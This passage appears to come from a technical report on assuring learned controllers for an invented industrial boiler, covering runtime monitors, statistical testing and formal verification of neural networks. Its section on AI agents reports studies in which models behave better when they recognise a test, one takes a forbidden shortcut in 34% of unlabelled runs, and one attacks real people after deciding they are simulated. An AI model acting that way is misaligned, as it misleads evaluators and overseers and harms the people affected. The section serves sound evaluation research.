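*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the practical value of Simplex depends on how conservative the estimate of the fallback controller's safe region is. If the boiler's engineers cautiously assumed a maximum rise of 1 bar a second, the monitor would act at 15.7 bar. A learned controller that saves fuel by running close to 20 bar might then save very little.

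Operators can end up turning off a runtime monitor that takes control needlessly. The F-16 fighter has a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, and in May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. To avoid this, the designers studied how late pilots would pull up, and aimed for the system to act only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible.

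Boiler operators who lose patience with a monitor might ask for a higher threshold. *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that raising thresholds merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety. The owners should find out why the monitor intervenes before they agree to raise the threshold.

Repeated switching between controllers can also wear out equipment. Suppose the monitor takes over at 17.7 bar and hands control back as soon as the conventional loop brings the pressure down to 17.6. The learned controller raises the pressure again, and the fuel valve wears out as the cycle repeats. One remedy is to latch the takeover, for example by returning control only after the pressure has stayed below 17 bar for ten minutes, or when an operator agrees. Damare and colleagues returned control only if the margin, at its current rate of change, would last for several more time steps. For one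 kind of inverter control, *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the safety filter activates only a finite number of times, though that number can still be large enough to wear out equipment.

### Certifying the monitor and its plant model

The monitor has to keep working when the AI's computer fails. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. If the decision module and baseline controller run on the same computer as the complex controller, an operating-system fault can crash either of them too. The boiler's monitor and fallback controller therefore belong on the PLC, especially if the supplier hosts the learned controller elsewhere. In *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted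 Autonomous Systems*, Ali, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) conclude that fast safety loops usually need local control, and they list certification of the fallback as an open problem.

Shared data can defeat a monitor, just as a shared transmitter could defeat the burner trip. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives the same warning about safety filters. The 0.3 bar allowance would not cover a sensor that drifted 2 bar low, so the monitor needs a second sensor or a way to recognize a false reading.

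The plant model needs separate evidence, because guarantees derived from it no longer hold if the real plant differs significantly from it. Damare and colleagues compared their mathematical model with a detailed simulator and found that the voltages differed by at most 0.21%, but the simulator is also a model. At the boiler, engineers could start at a safely low pressure, drop the load suddenly and measure the pressure rise. They could also time the complete takeover by the fallback controller, and repeat both tests after any change to the burner, fuel or valve.

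How engineers build the monitor determines how much it reduces the reliability required of the burner trip. For an independent monitor on an ordinary PLC, the owners can claim at most the tenfold credit for ordinary control. That would reduce the assumed demands from one a year to 0.1, and the trip would again need only SIL 1. To claim more, they would have to build the monitor, its sensor and its means of cutting the fuel to the same standard as the trip, and buying a better trip might serve them just as well.

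## What testing can show

A monitor limits the harm a learned controller can do, but the calculation for the hypothetical boiler still assumes that the controller causes about one demand a year on the burner trip. Testing can support or refute that figure. It works well for faults that appear every week but poorly for those that appear once a decade.

### From recorded data to full use

CISA recommends testing first on dedicated equipment, where crude models allow quick repetition, then on more realistic systems with hardware in the loop, and only then on the live plant. Hardware in the loop means real control equipment connected to a simulated process. For the boiler, a real PLC would send its valve commands to a computer that simulates the furnace and the steam.

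| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Offline data | Plainly wrong commands in recorded situations; reactions to faulty readings | What the boiler would have done after a different command |
| Simulation | Results of the AI's own commands, including in dangerous events | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware in the loop | Timing, message errors, whether the PLC enforces its limits | Real heat, valve wear, sensor drift |
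| Beside the live plant, without control | Reactions to real readings, gaps and noise | The plant's response to the AI |
| Limited live control | Real feedback within a narrow range | Behaviour outside that range |
| Full use | Ordinary service, including what operators do | Events that have not happened yet |

Offline tests can overstate a controller's performance if the developers split their records into training and test sets at random. Readings one minute apart are nearly identical, so the test set would be mostly near-copies of the training data. Holding back a whole winter of records for testing gives a fairer result.

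Shadow mode, in which the AI runs beside the live plant without controlling it, can't test how the AI responds to the effects of its own commands. Suppose the AI proposes a firing rate of 70% and the conventional loop, which is in control, chooses 55%. The next pressure reading results from the 55%, so the AI's errors never build on each other. A controller could make sensible proposals for a year and still start to oscillate once its own commands moved the fuel valve. Only simulation and live control test that feedback, so the owners need a stage of limited control even after a perfect year in shadow mode.

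### What to record

An assessor needs a log detailed enough to decide afterwards whether each command was right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes such a log for a safety monitor in a self-driving car. Each entry records one decision, with the software version, inputs and operating conditions at that moment. Reviewers then judge the decision by a rule, fixed in advance, for what the monitor should have done.

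The rule is easy to apply when the monitor did nothing, because the later readings show whether that was safe. If the monitor intervened, a safe outcome does not prove that the intervention was necessary. Reviewers have to work out what would have happened without it, usually in a simulator. At the boiler, they would have to do this for every takeover at 17.7 bar, and the log should distinguish needless takeovers from missed ones.

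The record should also include the test configuration, which researchers long neglected. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 studies from 2011 to 2018 and found none that focused on a precisely defined test configuration.

The assessor should see the failed and abandoned runs as well as the passing ones. Suppose a developer retrains the controller after each failed simulation and reports only the run that passes. If each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 versions will pass.

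### How long without a failure

A command is dangerous here if it would lead to a demand on the trip if left uncorrected. If such commands occur at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in a time *T* is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when *rT* is 3. A run of length 3/*r* with no dangerous commands therefore gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*. For a device that acts on demand, the same confidence takes about 3/PFD demands without a failure, where PFD is the probability of failure on demand.

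| Claim about the invented boiler | Faultless exposure for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| At most 1 dangerous command a year | 3 years |
| At most 0.1 a year | 30 years |
| At most 1 in 100,000 hours | About 34 years |
| Trip PFD of at most 0.002 | About 1,500 demands |
| At most 2 ruptures in 100,000 years | 150,000 years |

No boiler will need its trip 1,500 times in real operation, so engineers calculate the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) from the failure rates of its valves and sensors, which are known from thousands of similar devices. They can't do this for the learned controller because it isn't made of parts with known failure rates.

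One dangerous command during the test raises the total exposure needed from 3/*r* to about 4.7/*r*, and a second raises it to 6.3/*r*. A good controller can also fail the test. One with a true rate of 0.1 dangerous commands a year has a 26% chance of issuing at least one within three years, so a developer who wants to be confident of passing has to build a controller whose true rate is much lower than the claimed rate.

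If "no problems related to the model" means no dangerous failures, the four-year record at the ENEOS distillation column supports, by this calculation, a dangerous failure rate below about 0.75 a year. That would be enough for the boiler's assumption of one demand a year, but not for the 0.1 a year assumed for conventional control.

Thirty boilers running the same version of a control system in similar conditions could produce 30 years of experience in one year, but they would also share the same weather. A flaw that appears only in an extreme cold snap could affect all 30 in a bad winter and none in a mild one, so the owners would have much less than 30 years of independent evidence.

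### The classic argument about very low rates

Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to flight control in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

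Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by considering what an observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. Expecting it to run for a billion hours without failing would require a billion hours of failure-free operation as evidence, or a very strong prior belief that the program is reliable.

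Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the frequent faults appear first and each later one takes longer to find. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also warn that a bad fix can do unlimited damage. This is a particular concern for a learned controller, because its developers usually fix a fault by retraining the whole network.

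Much of this argument concerns stricter targets than the learned controller's. Butler and Finelli reserve "ultrareliability" for fewer than one failure in ten million hours, whereas the controller's target is roughly one in 10,000 hours. The rupture target for the whole boiler is in the ultrareliable range, but nobody has to test it directly. The owners can divide it into one demand a year, a trip PFD of 0.002 and a relief valve PFD of 0.01, each of which they can feasibly support with evidence.

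Dividing the target between layers works only if the layers fail independently, and separate tests of each layer cannot show that. Butler and Finelli raise this objection to software with several separately written versions. They argue that an experiment that could establish the versions' independence at very low failure rates would take as long as testing the whole system. Much of the argument for independence therefore has to rest on the physical separation of the trip and the controller.

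### Faster simulation

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. The boiler controller is fairly slow, issuing one command a minute. Supporting the claim of one dangerous command in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 faultless hours of testing, or 18 million commands. If a computer could simulate each minute in a tenth of a second, the test would take about three weeks instead of 34 years.

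Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. They think the limit is now whether testers can trust the test equipment and the *oracle*, the rule or program that judges each result. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because what testers can show depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it.

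Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the boiler simulator omits something that would make the controller fail. Faultless simulation could then justify no more than 90% confidence, whether it ran for three weeks or three years. The owners would gain more from improving the simulator than from running it longer.

Rare-event sampling uses the simulated time better. Testers make dangerous situations more common than they really are and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a large customer disconnects at full fire on one day in 10,000. The testers include the event in 1,000 simulated days, and 20 of those days end in a demand on the trip. The estimate is

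0.02 × 0.0001 × 365 ≈ 0.0007 demands a year from this cause.

Ordinary simulation would need about half a million days to produce one such demand. But the figure of one day in 10,000 is an input, so if the true frequency is one in 1,000, the answer is ten times too low. The method also provides no information about events that nobody thought to include. Salako and Muhammad note that these methods, which engineers have used to test self-driving cars, typically require detailed data or validated models.

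### Combining earlier evidence with operation

Bayesian methods combine what an assessor believed before operation with what happened during it. The result can depend heavily on the starting belief, so in *conservative Bayesian inference* the assessor states only a few justified beliefs and then assumes the worst case consistent with them.

In the boiler example, suppose the assessor is 90% confident from earlier work that the controller causes at most 0.1 dangerous commands a year, and the owners want to claim at most 1. In the worst case, a good controller only just meets 0.1, and a bad one is only just worse than 1. If *a* is the starting confidence, then after *t* faultless years

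confidence = a·e^(−0.1t) / [a·e^(−0.1t) + (1 − a)·e^(−t)].

| Starting confidence in 0.1 a year | Faultless operation for 95% confidence in at most 1 a year |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 years |
| 80% | 1.7 years |
| 90% | 10 months |

A starting confidence of 90% cuts the testing time from three years to ten months, but 50% saves nothing, so the supplier has to justify the 90%. It might point to eight earlier controllers that all met the target. For an observer with no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give the probability of another success after *n* successes in *n* attempts as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 9/10. But showing that even one of those eight met the target of 0.1 failures a year would take 30 faultless years, and there is no agreed way to measure how similar two control programs are.

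A single failure can undo the confidence gained from a long run of successes. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one wrong one. If the analysis separates false alarms from misses, the monitor needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore the assessor's confidence. An analysis that combines the two gives about a thousandth of that number, which may be dangerously optimistic. Under weaker starting assumptions, no number of further correct decisions is enough.

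A long run without faults can also mislead if conditions hardly change. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for doubt about whether successive decisions were independent, the confidence justified by a faultless run first rose with its length and then fell, because a very long run may only mean that conditions stayed easy. The boiler's owners should therefore report how many sudden load drops and cold starts the controller handled, as well as its hours of operation.

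*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that certifying an aircraft type does not require confidence in its whole service life at once. The first approval has to cover only a small fleet for perhaps six months, and that experience then supports approving a larger fleet for the next six. This gradual introduction is called *bootstrapping*. An observer with no prior opinion who has seen the boiler controller run faultlessly for a year should give it a 12/13 (92%) chance of running faultlessly for the next month, but only a 50% chance for the next year. This evidence supports short approvals much better than a permanent one. Short approvals expose the first users to more uncertainty, which is easier to accept when a conventional trip backs up the controller.

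### Defining the operating domain and measuring coverage

These figures apply only to conditions like those in the test, so the assessor needs a definition of the operating domain. Engineers usually first list the variables and their permitted ranges. They then add the relations between the variables, for example that the boiler may run at a low load only when the outdoor temperature is above a certain value.

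A simple way to measure coverage is to divide the domain into cells. Four variables with ten bands each give 10,000 cells. A year of readings at one a minute gives more than half a million records, but most may fall into a few hundred cells. The owners should report both the share of operating time that falls in tested cells and the share of possible cells that contain a test. The first figure might be 99% even if the cell for a cold day with a sudden loss of load is untested. Someone who knows the plant then has to decide which untested cells are physically impossible and which need a simulated or live test.

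Christensen and colleagues replace hand-drawn cells with a region derived from the records. Their method first merges records that the sensors cannot distinguish, so that repeated identical records do not enlarge the region. It keeps the number of visits separately, as evidence of coverage. The spacing between neighbouring records determines how far each one extends the region, and isolated records extend it very little. Engineers can also supply conditions that they know lie outside the domain, and the method shrinks the region until it excludes those conditions.

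One method of estimating a system's known domain from records was tested on data for two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one that advises climbing or descending and one that advises turning. The threshold was set to wrongly exclude about 10% of familiar conditions. More than 99% of the test points inside the estimated region belonged to the known domain. However, the region included only 59% of the valid points for the first system and 46% for the second, because the records did not cover large parts of the domain.

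In a separate test, the researchers removed all records from one part of the domain and checked whether the method would wrongly admit points there. The simplest alternative, a convex shape drawn tightly around the remaining data, admitted 55% of those points. The new method admitted 4.2%, and this fell to 0.55% when the researchers supplied the removed points as known exclusions.

The boiler's owners could use such a region to find gaps in their tests and to limit where the controller may run. The region would probably be too small at first, so the boiler would return to conventional control even when conditions were safe. More seriously, the region shows where data are plentiful, not where operation is safe. If operators often ran the boiler too close to its limit last winter, the region includes those hours. Christensen and colleagues also did not test what happens when conditions change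 between development and use, or when some records are mislabeled.

### When the simulator or the data stop matching the plant

Engineers can check a simulator against real events they did not use to build it. Suppose they replay 20 recorded load drops and find that the simulator underestimates the peak pressure by up to 0.4 bar. They should then treat any simulated pressure above 17.3 bar as reaching the monitor's threshold of 17.7 bar. Even if the next load drop resembles the first 20, there is about a 1 in 21 chance that the simulator will underestimate its peak by more than 0.4 bar. The largest error is more useful here than the average, because a simulator can closely match thousands of calm hours and still be wrong about the few seconds around a pressure peak.

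Testing a controller in the simulator it was trained in gives even weaker evidence. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works in the simulator, including commands that succeed only because of a modelling error, and a test in the same simulator would score those commands as successes. A second simulator that a different team builds from the boiler's physics could expose some of these commands, as could adding delays, sensor errors and valve faults that were absent from training.

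Old evidence also loses value when the plant changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving vehicle that moves to a setting with fewer adverse events. With 200 failure-free trials in the new setting and none from the old one, the conservative confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free trials from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9%. If the boiler's owners fitted a new burner, three good years with the old one would add similarly limited confidence, and only if the owners could argue that the new burner did not make the task harder. The safety case has to specify who watches for such changes after approval.

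### AI agents and test awareness

An agent's tasks vary more than a boiler's readings, so the main difficulty in testing one is collecting enough relevant cases. CAISO, California's grid operator, receives about 700 outage requests a day. To show with 95% confidence that an agent misses fewer than one dangerous conflict in 1,000, testers would have to run it on about 3,000 conflicts without a miss. CAISO receives 3,000 requests in less than five days, but most contain no conflict, so engineers would have to plant conflicts in realistic requests or collect them from years of records. The available test results are for agents doing general computer work.

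Agents may behave differently in tests than in service. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six handled these situations less well in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A wrong description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

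*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment on an Anthropic model, using a task that tempts agents to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Such a difference would make the model look better behaved in testing than in use. For the previous version, the rates were 57% and 53%. The added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may explain why it had an effect when a bare mention of testing had none at OpenAI. Assessors cannot correct test results by a standard factor, because the bias can run in either direction and can change from one version to the next.

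Hsu and Arnesen note that models often recognize when they are being tested. The formula 3/*r* assumes that the system behaves in service as it did in the test. If an agent can tell the two apart, a thousand faultless tests may show only how it behaves under test. Monitoring the agent in service may not reveal the difference either. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-deployment tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems monitorable. The boiler's learned controller is a much simpler case, since it receives a few plant readings and no text from which it could infer that it is being tested.

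Failures in a test still count against an agent. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which a model under test tried to attack real people outside the exercise. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An agent in a control room could likewise mistake a real breaker for a simulated one, so its test system should have no connection to live equipment.

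Shadow mode suits agents better than it suits the boiler controller, because many agent tasks end in a document that a person can check. An agent can work on real requests, with read-only access, while staff do the same work independently. The testers can then compare its error rates on real and planted requests. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the planted tests should not count towards a claim about live operation.

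## Formal verification of learned controllers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Zhang and Li note that IEC 61508 highly recommends formal verification for systems with high safety integrity levels.

One unsafe control action on the invented boiler is a high firing rate while steam demand is falling and the pressure margin is small. An engineer could rule this out with the property that, whenever the pressure reading is from 17 to 17.7 bar and the load is falling by more than 5% a minute, the controller commands a firing rate of at most 40%. This property concerns only the neural network. Proving that the pressure never exceeds 17.7 bar is much harder, since the proof must cover the network and the boiler together over time. Either proof applies only to one set of trained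 parameters, so engineers have to repeat it after retraining.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with two neurons and the output

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2),

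where x1 runs from −1 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 1. The task is to prove that y is never negative.

The simplest method works out the lowest and highest value of each quantity in turn:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | −1 | 2 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | 0 | 2 |
| x1 − x2 | −2 | 1 |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0 | 1 |
| y | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

Carrying ranges through the network like this is called *bound propagation*. The resulting bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. For y to reach −1, the first neuron would have to give 0 while the second gives 1. But the second gives 1 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, and then the first also gives 1, so y cannot reach −1. The bounds are loose because the method treats the two neurons' ranges as independent, even though both neurons share the same inputs.

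Better tools keep part of that information by bounding each neuron with a straight-line formula. Over its range, ReLU(x1 − x2) never exceeds (x1 − x2 + 2)/3, and ReLU(x1 + x2) is never below *a*(x1 + x2) for any slope *a* from 0 to 1. With *a* = 1/3,

y ≥ (x1 + x2)/3 − (x1 − x2 + 2)/3 = (2·x2 − 2)/3 ≥ −2/3.

The x1 terms cancel, which improves the bound from −1 to −2/3, the best any slope can give here. A slope of 1 would have given −4/3, worse than the plain interval bound, so tools search for good slopes.

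*Branching* finishes the proof by splitting the inputs according to the sign of x1 − x2:

- If x1 ≤ x2, the second neuron gives 0, so y = ReLU(x1 + x2), which cannot be negative.
- If x1 > x2, then x1 is positive, both sums are positive, and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which cannot be negative either.

The two cases cover every input, and the true range of y is 0 to 2. In the second case, plain intervals would still give −1, so the proof needs the formulas as well as the split.

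Every neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Tools therefore compute bounds first and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose. Given enough time, a tool either proves the property or finds a *counterexample*, an input that breaks it. If time runs out first, it returns "unknown".

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

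The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn and how sharply. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the original design looked up its advice in tables that took over 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers replaced the tables with 45 small neural networks that need about 3 MB. Each network covers one of the five possible previous advisories combined with one of nine ranges of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

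Each of the 45 networks has five inputs and 300 neurons. Researchers wrote ten properties and checked four on all of them and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. Early checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 neural-network verification competition, VNN-COMP, each check had a limit of 116 seconds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

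The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025, and 13 tools took part in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching and runs on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track (94%). The fourth-placed tool settled 78%, and a deliberately simple tool without branching settled 46%.

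| Network | Parameters | Average time limit per check | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
| Power-flow prediction | 4,000 to 680,000 | 10 minutes | 68 of 69 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

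A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some checks on the largest network involved changing only one pixel of the image, whereas the transformers, though about 2,000 times smaller, have internal functions that are harder to bound. The transformer benchmark also excluded easy cases. A boiler controller with a few inputs and a few hundred ReLU neurons would most resemble ACAS Xu, so checking single commands should take minutes.

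### Trusting a verification tool

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once on that input, but a proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition returned at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. One tool returned 955 of these after a late bug made its counterexamples invalid, while the winner returned one.

Some errors in verification tools may go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, 77 more than the competition's winner. But the benchmark's designers had filtered out most checks with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool could score well on it. ACT was wrong ten times elsewhere. The boiler's owners should at least run two tools written by different teams and test both on problems with known answers.

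AI has already reduced the work needed to build these tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It finished second in the competition, behind a tool that builds on research published since 2018. Vibecheck settled 3,108 checks and gave no wrong answers, including on 100 problems with known answers that the organizers use to expose faulty tools. The result is impressive, but giving no wrong answers in a competition does not prove that the code is free of errors.

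A tool can also output each proof in a form that a small, separate program can check. An assessor would then have to trust only the checker, whether people or an AI had written the rest. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal, but the 2026 competition did not require them, so its results do not show how much AI reduces the work of writing machine-checked proofs. Even if proofs took less work, the boiler's engineers would still have to choose the right property and measure how the boiler behaves.

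### Verified networks for power grids

Grid operators solve the AC optimal power flow problem to find the cheapest generator settings that keep voltages, lines and generators within their limits. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the solution for test grids with 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. The networks that predicted every voltage ran about 7,000 to 60,000 times as fast as a conventional solver.

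The researchers then used α,β-CROWN to bound the worst violation for loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. The tool only checks whether a violation can exceed a given size, so they ran it with different sizes to narrow the bound. They also trained a second set of networks with the computed bounds included in the training objective. The table shows how far a voltage could go beyond its limit, as a fraction of nominal voltage.

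| Grid | Ordinary training: worst of 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: proved ceiling | With bounds in training: worst of 5,000 tests | With bounds in training: proved ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

No load pattern in the range can exceed the ceiling, but the real worst case may be far smaller. The ceiling of 53 times nominal voltage is that high because the bounds were loose and the search stopped after five minutes. For the 793-bus network trained using bounds, the true worst violation is between 5% and 35% of nominal voltage. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that 35% may still be too much for widespread use. On the 57-bus grid, they proved that the network's solutions never overload a line.

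For the largest grid, the new training took 28 hours instead of 20, and the predictions matched the demand at individual buses less closely. The proven upper bounds on generator output also remained high, but an operator can cap a generator's setting from outside the neural network. Voltages and line flows follow from the physics of the whole grid, so an operator cannot cap them this way.

The choice of network affected what the researchers could prove. A smaller network predicted only the generator settings, and a conventional power-flow program calculated the rest. This design met demand exactly, but the verification tool could not carry its bounds through the program's repeated calculations, so the line flows remained unverified.

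The competition score of 68 out of 69 on power-flow networks shows that the verification tools work well, but not that the networks' predictions are safe for a grid. The checks vary the loads around a known workable case, and the designers adjusted the permitted violation until a simple search no longer found counterexamples easily.

### The network and the plant over time

A command that looks safe can still lead to an unsafe state several steps later. *Reachability analysis* starts with a set of possible plant states, such as every pressure from 15 to 16 bar. It bounds the commands the network could give in those states, uses a model of the plant to compute every state that could follow, and repeats the process from the new set. If no set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

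The computed bounds get looser at each step. Suppose the boiler's controller corrects half of any pressure deviation every minute, and the deviation starts at no more than 0.1 bar. After ten minutes, the actual deviation is at most about 0.0001 bar. Plain interval arithmetic treats the deviation and its correction as unrelated, so it allows for a correction in the wrong direction. Its bound on the deviation grows by half every minute and reaches 5.8 bar over the same ten minutes.

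Practical tools reduce this growth by keeping formulas that link the state to the command and by dividing the starting set into smaller pieces. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 problems. The networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the longest problem covers 40 seconds. None of the controlled systems is a power station or a chemical process.

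Proofs for a car keeping its distance took at most about three seconds. For a quadrotor drone, one tool needed 33 seconds and another almost an hour. A third succeeded only after its developers made the range of starting values 100 times narrower. No tool solved the full spacecraft-docking problem. The spacecraft appeared stable in simulation, but the set of possible states computed by one tool grew too large to be useful. The tools settled almost the same problems as in 2025, though one became considerably faster.

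How developers train a controller can affect verification time as much as the choice of tool. For a robot that had to avoid an obstacle, one tool took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained network, but two seconds to verify a network trained on sets of states instead of single points.

One way to avoid the time limit is to find a region that the plant never leaves. If every state in the region leads to one also in the region at the next step, the proof holds however long the plant runs. VNN-COMP included 12 checks of this kind for control systems with two to six state variables, and three tools settled all of them, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. A simplified boiler model might have a similar number of variables, but the heat stored in its furnace and its delayed response would make a suitable region harder to find.

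Published evidence on learned controllers for reactors and process plants still comes mainly from simulation and operation. Beja-Battais and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each of their reactor-control networks, and Yokogawa cites its controller's years of service on a distillation column.

### What a proof leaves open

The property being verified may be the wrong one, because a learned controller has no complete specification from which to derive it. Proving that the boiler's firing rate never exceeds 80% would be easy but of little use, since the PLC already enforces that limit. It would be more useful to prove that higher pressure never leads to a higher firing rate when everything else stays the same. The competition's new specification format, unlike the old one, can express such comparisons between two runs of a network.

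The plant model may also be wrong. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) notes that the models engineers use for design usually differ from the systems they deploy. In their study of ACAS Xu, Clavière and colleagues assume that both aircraft keep a constant speed, that the other aircraft flies straight, and that a turn command takes effect instantly, which they call "not quite realistic".

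A related ARCH problem shows how much such assumptions matter. An aircraft is about 130 feet above another and descending, and must not come within 100 feet of the other's altitude in the next ten seconds. Two tools agreed on these results:

| Initial descent (feet a second) | Pilot makes a middling response | Pilot makes the worst permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Safe | Safe |
| 22.5 | Safe | Too close |
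| 25.5 | Too close | Too close |
| 28.5 | Too close | Too close |

At 22.5 feet a second, the same networks pass or fail depending on what the analyst assumes about the pilot. Assumptions about timing can also change the result. A pendulum controller passed when three tools modelled it as issuing a new command every 0.05 seconds, but failed when a fourth modelled it as acting continuously. A proof for the boiler must therefore use the interval at which the PLC accepts commands.

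Rounding creates a smaller gap, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round their results and may round differently from one another. VNN-COMP used to accept counterexamples that satisfied the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property that another refuted, and both could count as correct. The organizers tightened the rule in 2026 but say that borderline cases still depend on the software and hardware. The boiler's engineers could prove a slightly stricter limit, such as 39.9% instead of 40%, and show that the rounding error on the PLC is always smaller than the difference.

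The proof also needs an assumption about how large sensor errors can be. The engineers can include the pressure sensor's error of 0.3 bar in the analysis by letting every reading differ from the true pressure by up to that amount. If the sensor drifts further, the network may respond to the false reading exactly as proved and still overheat the boiler.

An AI agent built on a large language model is far larger than the networks in these competitions, and there is no obvious way to express "never propose a harmful action" as numerical limits. The closest VNN-COMP problem involves verifying small classifiers that screen sentences after a language model has converted them to numbers. The winning tool settled all 1,080 checks and found counterexamples in 662. Each check covers a box around the numerical versions of a sentence's rewordings, and some points in that box may not correspond to any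 real sentence.

### Proving the monitor instead

Engineers can leave the network unverified and prove only that the runtime monitor and the fallback controller keep the plant safe. On the boiler, the monitor compares a reading with 17.7 bar, and the fallback is a conventional pressure loop with a few fixed settings. Both are much easier to analyse than a trained network, and the proof still holds after the network is retrained.

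Both kinds of proof depend on the plant model. If the assumed maximum pressure rise of 0.5 bar per second is too low, neither the monitor's proof nor a reachability proof for the network holds. Owners who can do only one more piece of work would gain more from measuring the actual maximum rate than from adding a second proof based on the assumed one.

Verifying the network is most valuable where the monitor has no good controller to fall back on, as at the ENEOS distillation column. Proofs about the network could help developers make takeovers less frequent there. On the boiler, proofs could support a lower estimate of how often the burner trip will be needed, but only for the causes that the verified properties cover.

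The boiler already has a conventional loop and a trip, so its owners should prove the monitor correct first. They could then run a verification tool on the network, mainly to look for counterexamples. Developers could use each counterexample to correct a specific bad command before the controller first moves the fuel valve.

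## Building the safety case and keeping it valid after changes

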